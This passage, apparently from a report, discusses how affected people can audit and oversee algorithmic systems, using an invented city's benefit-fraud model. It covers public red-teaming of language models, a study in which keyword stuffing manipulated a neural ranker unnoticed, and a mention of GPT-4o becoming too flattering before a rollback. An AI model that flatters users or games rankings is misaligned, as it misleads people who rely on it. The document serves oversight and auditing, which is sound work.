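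The charity asks minority claimants for copies of their forms. It receives 40 from people whom the city wrongly investigated and 40 from people it never investigated. Thirty people in the wrongly investigated group answered yes to the question the charity suspects, compared with 10 in the other group. If both groups are typical, about 120 of the minority's 160 wrongly investigated claimants answered yes, and so did 960 of the other 3,840. The risk of a wrongful investigation is then 11% for those who answered yes (120 of 1,080) and 1.4% for those who answered no (40 of 2,920). The charity should collect the forms before it announces which question it suspects, because people who remember answering yes may otherwise be more willing to take part.

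Some of those who answered yes do live with someone, so judges have to decide which answers were mistakes. The judges should work separately at first and be able to answer "can't tell". Participants in the Glasgow workshops felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and asked for a third option.

Judges will sometimes disagree because they know different things. Suppose two of ten judges read the minority language and find the translation of question 14 ambiguous, while the other eight rely on the city's original wording and find it clear. A majority vote would approve a translation that most of the judges cannot read, so the two who can read it should decide what it means.

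Other disagreements are about values. IndieLabel's testers were divided over a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when it was used to insult someone, while others objected to any use. Knowing the language better wouldn't settle this. Michelle Lam, who led the research, told Stanford HAI that developers need to see such differences and then explicitly choose a position for their system. An audit report should therefore give the split and describe who was on each side, instead of averaging the answers.

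The city also needs to know the cause before it can choose a repair. If it cooperates, its staff can change the answer to question 14 from yes to no on the 30 forms from wrongly investigated claimants who answered yes, then score the forms again. Suppose 24 of the 30 scores fall below the level that triggers an investigation. The model's use of question 14 then explains most of these cases, and the city can correct the translation and ignore the answer in the meantime. If no score falls, investigators may be reacting to the answer themselves, and retraining the model would not help. The finding should name the versions of the form and the model, give both comparisons and include examples that claimants have agreed to share. The city can then score the same forms again after each repair.

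| Step | What the auditors need | What they can do if the city refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Knowledge of how decisions affect people | The same, from reports and interviews |
| Form a hypothesis | A list of the information the model uses | Infer it from forms and letters |
| Collect cases | Records of people the city did and didn't investigate | Ask claimants for their own papers |
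| Judge outputs and settle disagreements | Judges who understand the cases, and rules agreed in advance | The same, with fewer cases |
| Find the cause | A way to score altered forms | Show a pattern, but not whether the model or the staff produced it |
| Deliver the finding | An official who has to respond | Publish it, lobby or go to court |

### Audits without the operator's help

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) lists six ways to audit social media platforms. Inspecting the code requires legal powers or the company's cooperation, and an API audit uses a data connection that the company provides. Outsiders can survey users, collect public pages automatically (a scraping audit), create fake users (a sock-puppet audit) or gather data from real ones (a crowd-sourced audit).

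Few of these methods suit the city. Its scores are not on public pages, and anyone who tested the model with invented benefit claims might commit the offence it is meant to detect. That leaves surveys and data from real claimants. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) presents a tool that lets web users in a similar position test how their personal attributes relate to the content a website recommends, without help from the site's owner or a regulator.

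Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran a much larger crowd-sourced audit. Its browser extension, RegretsReporter, let people report YouTube videos that they regretted watching. Mozilla's 2021 analysis covered 3,362 reports from 1,662 volunteers. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but people also find many videos they enjoy through recommendations, so this figure doesn't show that the recommendations were at fault. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is better evidence, though people who join such a project may already distrust recommendations.

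In 2022 Mozilla used the extension for an experiment with about 22,700 people. The extension added a button for rejecting a video, and Mozilla randomly assigned which of YouTube's own controls the button activated for each person. For a comparison group, the button activated none. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%. Because the controls were assigned at random, differences between the volunteers can't easily explain this result. The experiment allowed users to test YouTube's controls without needing the company's permission.

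Ride-hailing drivers have used their own records in a dispute about pay. A driver who receives $12 from a $20 fare knows that the company kept 40%, but not whether this is normal. FairFare, a tool that researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado, combines drivers' trip records to estimate the share that companies keep. Over 18 months it collected more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Union organisers told the researchers that the results helped shape and pass Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, a 2024 law that requires the companies to disclose more about fares and pay. The researchers did not have to rely on company data, but the claim about the law is the organisers' own, and the union was also campaigning in other ways. The 45 volunteers may also be unlike most drivers in the state. Still, lawmakers would have known less about drivers' earnings from the companies' figures and individual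 complaints alone.

Volunteers in Chicago re-examined the police's labels for complaints against officers. The police had published only their own summaries of the complaints until 2020, when a judge ordered the release of the full text after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation. *The Data are Clear*, by the director of HRDAG, a non-profit group that analyses human rights data, describes how hundreds of volunteers met in reading groups and sorted complaints into categories by hand. Two data specialists used these labels to train a model that assigns texts to categories, and applied it to the larger collection of complaints.

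The police had often played down complaints. The official summaries described some incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape as something more routine, such as an improper search. Volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had failed to respond to reports of missing people, which led to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize. HRDAG, which worked on the project, gives no error rate for the classifier, so its account is better evidence for the faults the volunteers noticed than for the accuracy of the automatic labels.

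The city's claimants could do something similar with files that investigators have marked as fraud. They might read 500 of them, separate lies from honest mistakes, and train a classifier to find likely mistakes among the rest. People would have to read the files the classifier picked out before the city changed any decision. The claimants would also need access to the files, and getting access took a lawsuit in Chicago.

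In all these projects, an organisation collected and analysed the data. Eticas Foundation objects that many proposals for end-user audits, including companies' bounty challenges, shift the burden to individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. They can also exclude vulnerable communities with poor access to digital tools. Paying people wouldn't remove that barrier, but it would make the work less exploitative. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes plans to pay people without security training who use WeAudit, a tool for auditing AI that generates text or images.

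### Tools that fit the people who use them

MonitrLLM is a free software tool that links each chatbot conversation to the user's purpose and their account of how it went. A chatbot's thumbs-up button records only whether the user liked an answer, not what they needed it for. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week trial with 26 students at a US university who used ChatGPT. The students filled in a short form in their browser and pasted in a link to the conversation. They submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194.

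The students rated their satisfaction with these conversations at 4.19 out of 5 on average, but reported that 45 of the 194 (23%) had failed in some way. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges but noted that the answers were inaccurate about a tenth of the time. Neither the rating nor the transcript would have revealed that failure. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is more a sign of difficulty than of interest. Harder tasks also need more prompts, so length may not have caused the failures.

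Participants chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% cannot be read as a failure rate for all student use. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Only seven conversations were classed as containing factual errors, and the researchers treat that number as a minimum. The city could not adopt the tool unchanged, because a fraud score comes with no conversation for a claimant to share. The printed code on each investigation letter could replace the link if the city agreed to attach the score and the information behind it.

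General-purpose tools may also not test for the right kind of error. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public primary schools in Hawai'i, where schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching. Fifteen of the teachers had used AI in their work. The researchers showed them real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a conversation in which Captain Cook described his time in Hawai'i as a feat of navigation. The teachers then sketched tools to help them find problems in outputs like these.

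Teachers in one workshop wanted to see who wrote a source, who taught that writer, and who taught the writer's teacher. Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary between practitioners, so a fact-checker that looked for one correct version could reject a legitimate one. Other teachers asked to see which perspectives an answer included or left out, and wanted a way for both teachers and pupils to flag bad outputs.

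The teachers differed in which harms they recognised. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive because plantations played a part in Hawai'i's colonisation, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. Teachers in that workshop also looked at a faulty image of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp, and said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the image and predicted that many teachers new to the islands would use it without hesitation. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose sending uncertain cases to more experienced members of the community.

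This raises the problem of who would appoint those members. One workshop favoured oversight by state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred each school to run its own system. The tools exist only as designs, so the study shows what these teachers want from an audit but not whether the tools would help them find more errors.

### Public red-teaming

*Red-teaming*, a term from computer security, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In public red-teaming, lay people try to make a general-purpose AI model produce harmful outputs. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested eight language models in August 2023. Their conversations covered 21 topics, including security attacks, misinformation and human rights. Adversarial Nibbler, which began a month earlier, was a public challenge to find prompts that made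 image generators fail.

Red-teaming and bug bounties differ from the reporting schemes that Dai and colleagues propose. Red-teaming often takes place before release and involves selected groups, while their schemes would be open to everyone a system affects for as long as it is in use. Bug bounties usually treat each fault separately, so people may not notice when many small faults harm the same group.

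Critics of public red-teaming object that the organisers' framing limits what participants can call a harm. Organisers choose the model, the time available, the categories and the kind of evidence that counts, which is usually a prompt and the bad output it produced. With this evidence, a participant can show that a model insults a group of people, but not that it was trained on artists' work without their consent, that it will put people out of work, or that a public office shouldn't use it at all. An event can therefore produce thousands of reports without letting anyone raise their main objection. Some participants have also worried that companies gain valuable data from them while appearing to listen.

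The limits are useful because when a hundred people test a model for the same fault, developers can compare the results and check whether a repair worked. A discussion about jobs may matter more to the participants, but it doesn't produce a test that an engineer can repeat. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, tried to do both at one event, where participants searched for faults and explored how AI might be used in Black life. One participant found that the event gave beginners too much too soon.

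If the invented city introduced a chatbot to explain benefits, it could ask claimants what worried them before showing them its own list of harms. It could then run some tests on fixed topics and leave time for tests that the claimants devised. Objections to using a chatbot at all would have to go to someone other than the engineers, because no change to its answers could resolve them.

### What lay and specialist testers find

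IndieLabel offers some of the best evidence on this question because experts had already audited the software its users audited. The users found both known faults and less familiar ones. But the users and experts worked at different times and with different resources, so the comparison can't show which group is better at finding faults.

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, planted a fault to see whether lay auditors would notice it. They held three workshops at the University of Glasgow in late 2025 with 21 people, most of them under 35. The participants searched a copy of Wikipedia with two programs that rank results. One matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to judge how well each page fitted the query's meaning.

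For the query "famous doctor", the keyword program scored 0.09 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, and the neural program scored a perfect 1. Participants also preferred the neural program, but they noticed that the doctors in its results were mostly men and mostly European, which the score did not reflect. However, the researchers had earlier shown participants a Wikipedia search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity in gender and ethnicity, so participants already knew of this kind of fault.

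The last task used the neural program and the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which moved the biography from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the results as genuine until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the program during earlier tasks. That is plausible, but inattention could also explain it, because every group did the tasks in the same order. Specialists did not take the test and might also have missed the biography. Organisers could vary the order of the tasks and tell participants from the start that some results may be faulty.

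In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared lay people's judgements about which groups AI systems might harm with their own. They asked 110 people to assess descriptions of up to three government AI systems each, from a set of 13. In 81.5% of the responses, people named at least one group that the researchers thought the system might harm, but on average they named only 51.6% of the groups on the researchers' list. They usually recognised risks related to race or national origin, but identified age in only 43% of the cases where the researchers expected it, and parental status in 29%.

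The participants in Jackson and colleagues' study were online workers with no personal stake in the systems, and they had first seen a worked example featuring a social worker who cared about fairness. People who claim benefits might do better than these workers when assessing a benefits system, but worse when assessing a system they don't know. The researchers also treated their own list of groups as correct, so they counted a false positive when participants added a group that was not on it, such as veterans. The study could therefore measure which groups lay people missed, but not which ones the researchers had missed.

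The city could compare claimants with specialists by planting ten faults in a set of test cases and giving both groups the same cases. If the claimants find six faults and the specialists seven, with four in common, the two groups together find nine. If the specialists' seven include all six that the claimants found, the claimants add nothing on that test. Planted faults are ones somebody has already thought of, so the city would also have to let claimants choose some of the tests to find out whether they notice problems that nobody at the city has imagined.

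## Standing panels and the power to change a system

Once claimants have found a fault, somebody has to make the city deal with it. An audit team that disbands after its report can't do this, nor can it respond if a later update brings the fault back. A *standing panel* is a body that includes affected people or their representatives and monitors a system for as long as the operator uses it.

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has such a panel for AI. Its 14 patients learn the basics of AI and discuss tools in monthly focus groups, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026). Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* reports that members are paid and assess one tool at a time in groups of four. They first get a plain-English account of what the tool does, why its proposers want it and what evidence there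 is of how well it works. Ethicists analyse transcripts of the discussions, add the views of clinicians and developers, and send recommendations to the hospital's leaders.

Mello, Nag and colleagues call the arrangement feasible and valuable in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026). After a year, Mello reported that patients who know the hospital well can point out problems in the workflow around a tool, and that involving them had not delayed the assessments. These judgements come from people who run the panel or sit on it. The panel has also mostly dealt with decisions before launch, since Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* describes the tools the panel assesses as proposals. A panel for the city's fraud scoring would have to follow a system that is already running and may be retrained by its supplier every month.

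### What a panel needs

The panel needs a written mandate, and a narrow one can make it useless. If the mandate covered only the fraud model, members couldn't discuss the mistranslation of question 14, which is a fault in the form. The mandate should cover the form, the letters, how investigators use the scores, and whether the city should score claims at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges state agencies to ask whether to use AI at all before they discuss how to use it.

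If 30 members served three-year terms and ten left each year, two thirds of the panel would always have at least a year's experience. The benefits office should not be able to dismiss a member who criticises it.

Panel members need to see the test results for each version, the error rates by group, the complaints and the supplier's contract. They also need the right to ask for figures that nobody has produced yet. The contract must require the supplier to provide these figures, or the city may be unable to give the panel the data it promised.

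Technical help should come from outside the benefits office. Policing Project's *Overview of Community Advisory Boards* (2021) reports that members of US police advisory boards often lack the technical understanding to discuss policy. It recommends that police forces train members and that academics and civil liberties groups also speak at meetings. Training helps a claimant follow an analyst's answer, but checking the answer requires someone who can work with the data. The panel could choose its own statistician, who would cost 12,000 euros a year for 20 days' work at 600 euros a day.

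Thirty people can't meet for every monthly update. Groups of five could take turns examining the test results before each launch, with each member doing this twice a year. The full panel could meet quarterly, and sooner if a group found something serious. The two days of examining results and four quarterly meetings would take six days per member. At 100 euros a day, that would cost 18,000 euros a year for all 30 members. The panel should publish its own advice, together with the city's answer, so that officials can't quote only the parts they like.

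Even a well-equipped panel may have little influence. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, which concerns a university hospital in Quebec, notes that earlier studies tie patients' influence to clear roles, information and decision-making authority, and to managers' willingness to involve them. No mandate can guarantee that willingness, which is one reason to give a panel formal powers.

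### From being informed to a veto

The table lists the powers a panel might have, from weakest to strongest. Each is more useful in combination with those above it.

| Power | What it would mean in the city | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The panel hears about updates, error rates and complaints | Nobody has to ask what it thinks of them |
| Advising | The panel makes recommendations | The city may ignore them |
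| Right to a reasoned reply | The city accepts each recommendation by a deadline or explains in writing why not | A well-written refusal is enough |
| Ordering an audit | The panel chooses the question and the auditor, and the city provides the data | The audit may confirm a fault that nobody repairs |
| Suspending use | The panel stops one rule, or the whole system, for a limited time | Some real fraud may go undetected |
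| Vetoing renewal | The city can't extend the supplier's contract without the panel's consent | The chance comes only every few years |

A right to a reasoned reply takes few resources to provide, and the board that reviews requests for INSIGHT's eye scans already has a version of it. A reasoned reply commits the city to a claim that somebody can check. If the city replies that the translation of question 14 is accurate, the panel can show the question to another translator.

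A panel that can suspend a system but can't order an audit must either leave a suspected fault alone or suspend the system without confirming the fault. The veto on renewal is slow, but it can influence a supplier long before the panel uses it, because a supplier that will need the panel's consent in two years has a reason to answer its questions now.

### Police advisory boards and privacy commissions

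US police forces have worked with community advisory boards since the 1960s, and many more set them up in the 2010s after police violence against Black people. In a national study for the Policing Project, Julian Clark and Barry Friedman visited boards and interviewed the people involved. The Policing Project's *Community Advisory Boards*, which introduces the results, concludes that forces too often use boards to signal a commitment to the public "without really working with the public". Boards usually only advise, and their members are usually unpaid and chosen by the police chief. Kaminski and Malgieri quote Clark and Friedman as having come to question the usefulness of boards "in many cases".

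The study advises towns to decide first whether to have a board at all, since running one well takes years of effort and other methods may suit them better. If a town goes ahead, the board needs staff, a budget and a charter that defines how the police must respond to its suggestions. Visits and interviews are a good way to learn why boards fail, but they can't establish how often a board has changed a policy.

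Individual cases don't settle whether standing panels can change a system either. In Rochester, New York, a community board issued a report on police body cameras already in use. CITY Magazine's *Coalition finds pluses, minuses in RPD's body-worn camera use* quotes the board's co-chair calling this the first time citizens had received such authority to examine police practices. The board gained access and published a judgement, but that is not the same as changing how officers use the cameras. Members' own opinions are even weaker evidence. In a survey that Los Angeles police leaders released in 1996, more than three quarters of board members thought their boards were having a positive impact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s Citizen Advisors Praise Panels, Study Finds*.

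Residents of Oakland, California, protested against a planned surveillance system that included cameras in schools and public housing. In response, the city created the Privacy Advisory Commission, which deals specifically with surveillance. At least six of its nine members must live in Oakland. The by-laws also ask the mayor to look for members with certain backgrounds, such as a privacy lawyer or activist, an auditor, a computer security professional and someone from law enforcement who has used surveillance equipment. This brings technical knowledge onto the commission, but it may leave less room for people whose main qualification is their experience of being under surveillance.

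The commission has reviewed facial recognition, licence plate readers and devices that track mobile phones, but a list of reviews doesn't show what it changed. Kaminski and Malgieri describe it as a particularly salient example of a board with a say on surveillance. They also cite a 2021 article from The Oaklandside, a local news site, with a headline about some people questioning whether the commission was working. Its clearest achievement is making the review of surveillance technology a regular part of city business.

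Seattle's panel advises elected politicians. City departments need the council's approval for new surveillance technology, and a seven-member working group assesses how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five members must represent organisations that serve or protect groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. The working group can't block a purchase itself, but its assessment goes to the council, which makes the final decision. For the fraud model, the equivalent would be a council vote on each contract renewal after the panel had published its assessment.

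### The proposal for decision subject representatives

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published Lenhart's proposal for a federal programme of decision subject representatives. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, would take on representatives as special government employees. They would advise on a system's risks, on tests before the agency awards a contract and on monitoring afterwards. NIST would involve representatives in drafting standards for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Congress would allow future AI regulators to appoint them, using wording Lenhart adapted from a 2012 drug law.

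The representatives would advise but have no power to stop a system. Lenhart recognises that such a programme can become participation just for show, and wants every pilot evaluated for how the representatives affected final decisions.

The model for standing panels is the patient representative programme at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Lenhart traces to the demands of patients during the AIDS epidemic. The programme now has a few hundred representatives, who can see confidential information about the products under review. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* reports that some advisory committees have no patient representative and that representatives can't always vote.

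The influence of patient representatives on FDA advisory committees is hard to isolate. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 committee meetings and finds that the FDA's later action matched the committee's recommendation in 75 cases, or 85%. But the median committee had 15 members, and *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found an average of one patient representative per meeting. The agreement rate doesn't show whether that representative influenced the other 14 members. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not measure the effect of non-expert members separately.

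Patients have also applied pressure from outside the committees. When the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, an advocacy organisation brought hundreds of patients, carers and supporters to the hearing. The committee voted 7 to 3 against approval because the evidence of benefit was too weak. The head of the FDA's drug centre disagreed, and the agency approved the drug. Ellis Unger, an FDA official, objected that listening to patients does not mean "basing drug approvals on anecdotal testimony that is not corroborated by data". Many people believed the campaign had swayed the decision, though the timing alone can't prove it.

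Unger's distinction also applies to the city. Claimants' stories are a good reason to investigate and perhaps to suspend a rule for a few weeks, but a permanent change should also be based on the records.

### How a finding becomes a change

A panel's finding can still fail to change the software. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, an analysis of clinical AI, argues that patients' input remains only consultative unless some part of the organisation is responsible for receiving and acting on it. In the city, one named official, such as the deputy head of benefits, could have that responsibility, along with the authority to switch off a rule without the supplier's agreement.

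Severity levels determine how fast this official must decide. Level one could cover faults that are currently stopping payments, with a decision due in two working days. Level two might cover faults that cause needless investigations but don't affect payments, with a decision due in ten working days. Confusing wording that hasn't yet hurt anyone could wait for the next quarterly meeting. If the panel and the official disagree about the level, the more severe one should apply until an ombudsman decides. If the official misses a deadline, the rule should be switched off automatically, because otherwise the delay would harm claimants.

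The quickest remedy is often a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. A rollback helped OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but it works only if the earlier version lacked the fault. The bad translation of question 14 may predate every version of the model. Rolling back can also restore faults that the update had fixed. The city might do better to make the model ignore the answer to question 14, or to have caseworkers read the affected claims before anyone opens an investigation.

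None of this helps the people the city has already investigated. To repair the harm, the city has to search its records for everyone in the same position, including those who never complained. It has to pay them what it withheld and remove any wrong fraud label, including from the training data. It should then publish what it found, how many people the fault affected, what it changed and who made the decision. If it refuses to act, it should answer publicly in the same way.

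### The Participation Ledger

An update to an AI system could undo a repair made after a complaint, and by then everyone who remembers the complaint may have left. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (February 2026), Mushkani proposed a *Participation Ledger* to prevent this. This machine-readable register links what people contributed to what the developers changed and to a test of whether the change still works.

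Mushkani gives the example of a workshop on a waterfront promenade. Residents notice that an AI image generator leaves out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records this as a *contribution*, which includes the text that produced the images, the residents' reasons, their consent, their pay and the uses they allow. A sample entry lists a resident under a pseudonym, with a payment of 50 Canadian dollars and permission to keep the material for three years. Residents could, for example, let developers use their work to test a model but not to train it.

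The developers then alter the generator's instructions and safeguards. They record this as a *change* and link it to the contribution. They also attach a *test*, here a fixed set of requests and a scoring guide that the residents wrote. The ledger stores the result each time someone runs the test on a version of the model. The first version passes, but a later one leaves out the paths again and fails.

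The facilitator then issues a *capability voucher*, which pauses image generation until the developers have repaired the model and it passes the test. The residents who contributed the test earn a *participation credit* for catching the fault. A credit has no fixed value, so each organisation decides what it will pay for one. Credits can go to a pseudonym or a group. A test can also earn credits when it is part of a scheduled check, because otherwise contributors would earn money only when the system got worse.

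Paying people in credits gives them a reason to submit many trivial tests. Mushkani suggests capping credits and paying only for tests that stay in use over several releases and affect whether a version passes.

Operators may also be tempted to rewrite an embarrassing entry. The ledger therefore gives every entry a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. Each entry can also include the previous entry's hash. Anyone who alters an old entry leaves a mismatch that an auditor can detect. Hashes don't help if the operator never recorded the complaint. One safeguard is to let a community representative sign each change, or to block any release that has no test attached.

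A voucher works only where the organisation that adopted the ledger controls the system. The city could keep a faulty version out of its own benefits office but couldn't make the supplier withdraw it from other cities. Mushkani offers a model contract clause that requires the supplier to provide an up-to-date ledger with each release and treats failure to do so as a breach.

Mushkani has so far tested the ledger's format but not the scheme's effects. A software check confirmed that sample entries fit the ledger's structure. Mushkani also searched the public documents of four urban AI projects for the information a ledger would need. Three described how they recruited people, but only one gave its terms of payment, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. Mushkani had worked on some of these projects, and other information may exist in unpublished files. The proposal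 includes a plan to interview 8 to 15 procurement staff, community representatives and engineers about whether the scheme is practical. No operator has yet shown that a voucher can stop a release or that credits reward useful work.

The permanent record may be the biggest drawback for benefit claimants. Claimants who already fear the city may not want it to keep their complaints in a register that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. Mushkani's design permits pseudonyms and stores sensitive material separately, but Mushkani concedes that keeping a record auditable can conflict with a person's right to withdraw from it.

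### A suspended rule in the invented city

Suppose the city gives its panel the power to order a test and to suspend a single rule for up to 60 days. The charity brings the panel the 12 reports that mention question 14, along with the forms it collected from 80 claimants.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The panel sends its complaint to the deputy head of benefits and records it in a ledger. It rates the fault level one because some claimants lose payments during an investigation. It also orders a test. |
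| 2 | Staff rescore the 30 forms on which wrongly investigated claimants had answered yes, with the answer changed to no. The panel's statistician confirms that 24 no longer trigger an investigation. |
| 3 | The deputy head wants a longer review before acting. The panel votes 20 to 8 to suspend the use of question 14 on translated forms. |
| 4 | Staff set the model to treat every answer to that question on those forms as no. The rest of the system keeps running. |
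| 5–25 | A translator and several minority claimants rewrite the question. The same 30 people answer it again. Only three say yes, and all three do share their home. |
| 35 | The deputy head lets the model use answers to the new question but not to the old one. The city publishes its reasons, and the 30 forms become a test for every new version. |

Of the 160 minority claimants wrongly investigated each year, about 120 had answered yes. If the 30 forms are typical, the suspension prevents 80% of those 120 cases, or 96 a year. The minority's rate of wrongful investigation then falls from 4% to 1.6%, slightly below everyone else's. The 80% figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 30 forms, but the rate would fall substantially even if the true share were 60%.

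The 96 cases amount to eight a month, so waiting three months for the panel's next regular meeting would have led the city to wrongly investigate about 24 more people. If ignoring the question lets five real frauds a year go undetected, the city would miss fewer than one on average during a 60-day suspension. Because the panel can suspend a single rule, it can stop this fault without shutting down the entire system.

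The city still has to find the people it had already harmed when the panel complained. If it had used the bad translation for three years, there would be about 360 of them, and most would never have reported anything.

### Capture, exhaustion and confidentiality

An operator can gain influence over a panel without paying its members directly. Kanter and Mankowitz studied 234 voting meetings of FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. The study doesn't establish whether the ties changed any votes.

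The city's panel would face the same risk if the software supplier gave money to a claimants' charity. The city could require members to declare publicly who funds their organisations and to stay out of votes on a funder's product. This would be better than banning everyone with links to such organisations, which would be too harsh because 59% of the patient representatives in the study belonged to one and may have learned much of what they knew there.

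How members are appointed also affects whether people trust them. The Policing Project found that communities may see members as partisan if the police appoint them, and the police may see members as political if politicians appoint them. Selection by lot avoids both suspicions. Members can still grow friendly with the staff they meet every few weeks, so fixed terms are useful even when everyone behaves well.

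Fixed terms also limit exhaustion, which the Policing Project found could affect even committed members. The project recommends rules for replacing people who stop attending, and paid staff to prepare agendas and take notes. Members can also tire of the work when it seems futile. Someone who has raised the same translation error at three meetings may stop coming, and setting a deadline for replies would do more to keep that person than providing lunch.

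Some of what a panel needs to know has to stay private. Claimants' files contain details about their health and families, and a public list of the answers that raise a fraud score would help people cheat. The Center for Court Innovation's *Community Advisory Boards* (2014) describes a trade-off between open meetings, which bring in new voices, and closed ones, which allow deeper discussion of sensitive information. The city's panel could divide each meeting into a public part and a closed part. Its statistician could work with the files while members saw only totals.

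Making every document confidential would also stop panel members from telling other claimants what they have learned or asking them whether it sounds right. The city should therefore have to justify each restriction, and the ombudsman should be able to lift it. Members must always be free to publish their conclusion, even when they can't publish all the evidence.

### Whether an unelected panel should hold a veto

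Voters don't elect a panel that a city draws by lot, and they can't remove it. If it stops the fraud model and the city loses money, taxpayers bear the cost and the council takes the blame. Robert Califf made a related argument about medicines when he led the FDA. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a US newsletter on drug safety, quotes him as saying in 2023 that the decision to approve a drug "should be made by full-time civil servants" and that committees exist to give advice. The newsletter replies that votes matter because they record each member's overall view. A recorded vote still doesn't give a committee the power to block a decision.

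Others want panels to have more power. Kaminski and Malgieri cite the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who calls for communities to hold a veto over algorithms in the criminal justice system. Voters may not have chosen the panel, but they also never chose the analyst who set the threshold for a fraud investigation, or the supplier that decided how the model would treat question 14. However, those people work under officials whom the council can dismiss, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection that the panel is unelected.

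It would be better for elected politicians to grant the power and be able to overrule its use. The council could pass a rule that lets the panel suspend part of the system for 60 days, and could end any suspension early by a public vote with written reasons. The panel would then decide what happens while the facts are unclear, and the council would remain responsible for the final decision. A panel's refusal to renew a contract could trigger a council vote, much as Seattle's council has to approve surveillance technology. A permanent veto is harder to defend, because a panel that was wrong about the evidence could block a useful system and no one could correct the mistake.

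How much power a panel can safely have also depends on what happens when the system stops. The city can investigate fewer people for two months with little harm. But if a hospital suddenly switched off software that decides which patient a nurse sees first, some patients could wait dangerously long. A panel there should be able to order a switch to a fallback that staff have already practised, such as assessment by a senior nurse, but not to turn the software off without one.

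## What the law requires

No EU or US federal law obliges a city to set up a panel of claimants that can suspend its fraud scoring. Kaminski and Malgieri, who surveyed privacy and AI laws on both sides of the Atlantic, knew of none that obliges a company or agency to follow affected people's recommendations. A panel like the invented city's would therefore depend on a local decision. The law does give affected people some smaller rights, mostly to get information and to complain, and it gives a few groups more.

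Much of what EU legislators have written about involving affected people in AI is in recitals and guidance, which aren't binding. The numbered *articles* of EU legislation are binding. The *recitals* printed before them explain the legislators' reasons and help courts interpret the articles, but create no duties of their own. A company that ignores an authority's guidance may still have to explain why.

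### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on the developers and operators of systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use, including those that public authorities use to assess people's entitlement to benefits or to reduce or reclaim payments, so an EU city's fraud scoring would very probably count. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed many of its duties.

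| Article | Who must do what | Applies from | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| 26, operators' duties | Operators must monitor the system, keep its logs and notify workers and people subject to its decisions | As for Article 14 | The same fines, but each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
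| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private operators must assess risks to affected groups before first use | 2 December 2027 | Penalties that each country sets |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Developers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Disputed | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |
| 73, serious incidents | Developers must report them to the authorities | Disputed | As for Article 72 |
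| 85, complaints | Authorities must take complaints about breaches of the Act into account | 2 August 2026 | The complainant has no right to a particular outcome |
| 86, explanations | Operators must explain the system's role in a harmful decision to the person concerned, on request | 2 August 2026 on paper | Penalties that each country sets |

None of these articles requires anyone to ask affected people what to measure. Under Article 26, the operator chooses who oversees the system. Overseers need competence, training and authority, but they don't need to have been scored by such a system themselves. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Article 26 doesn't require the employer to consult them, though national labour law may.

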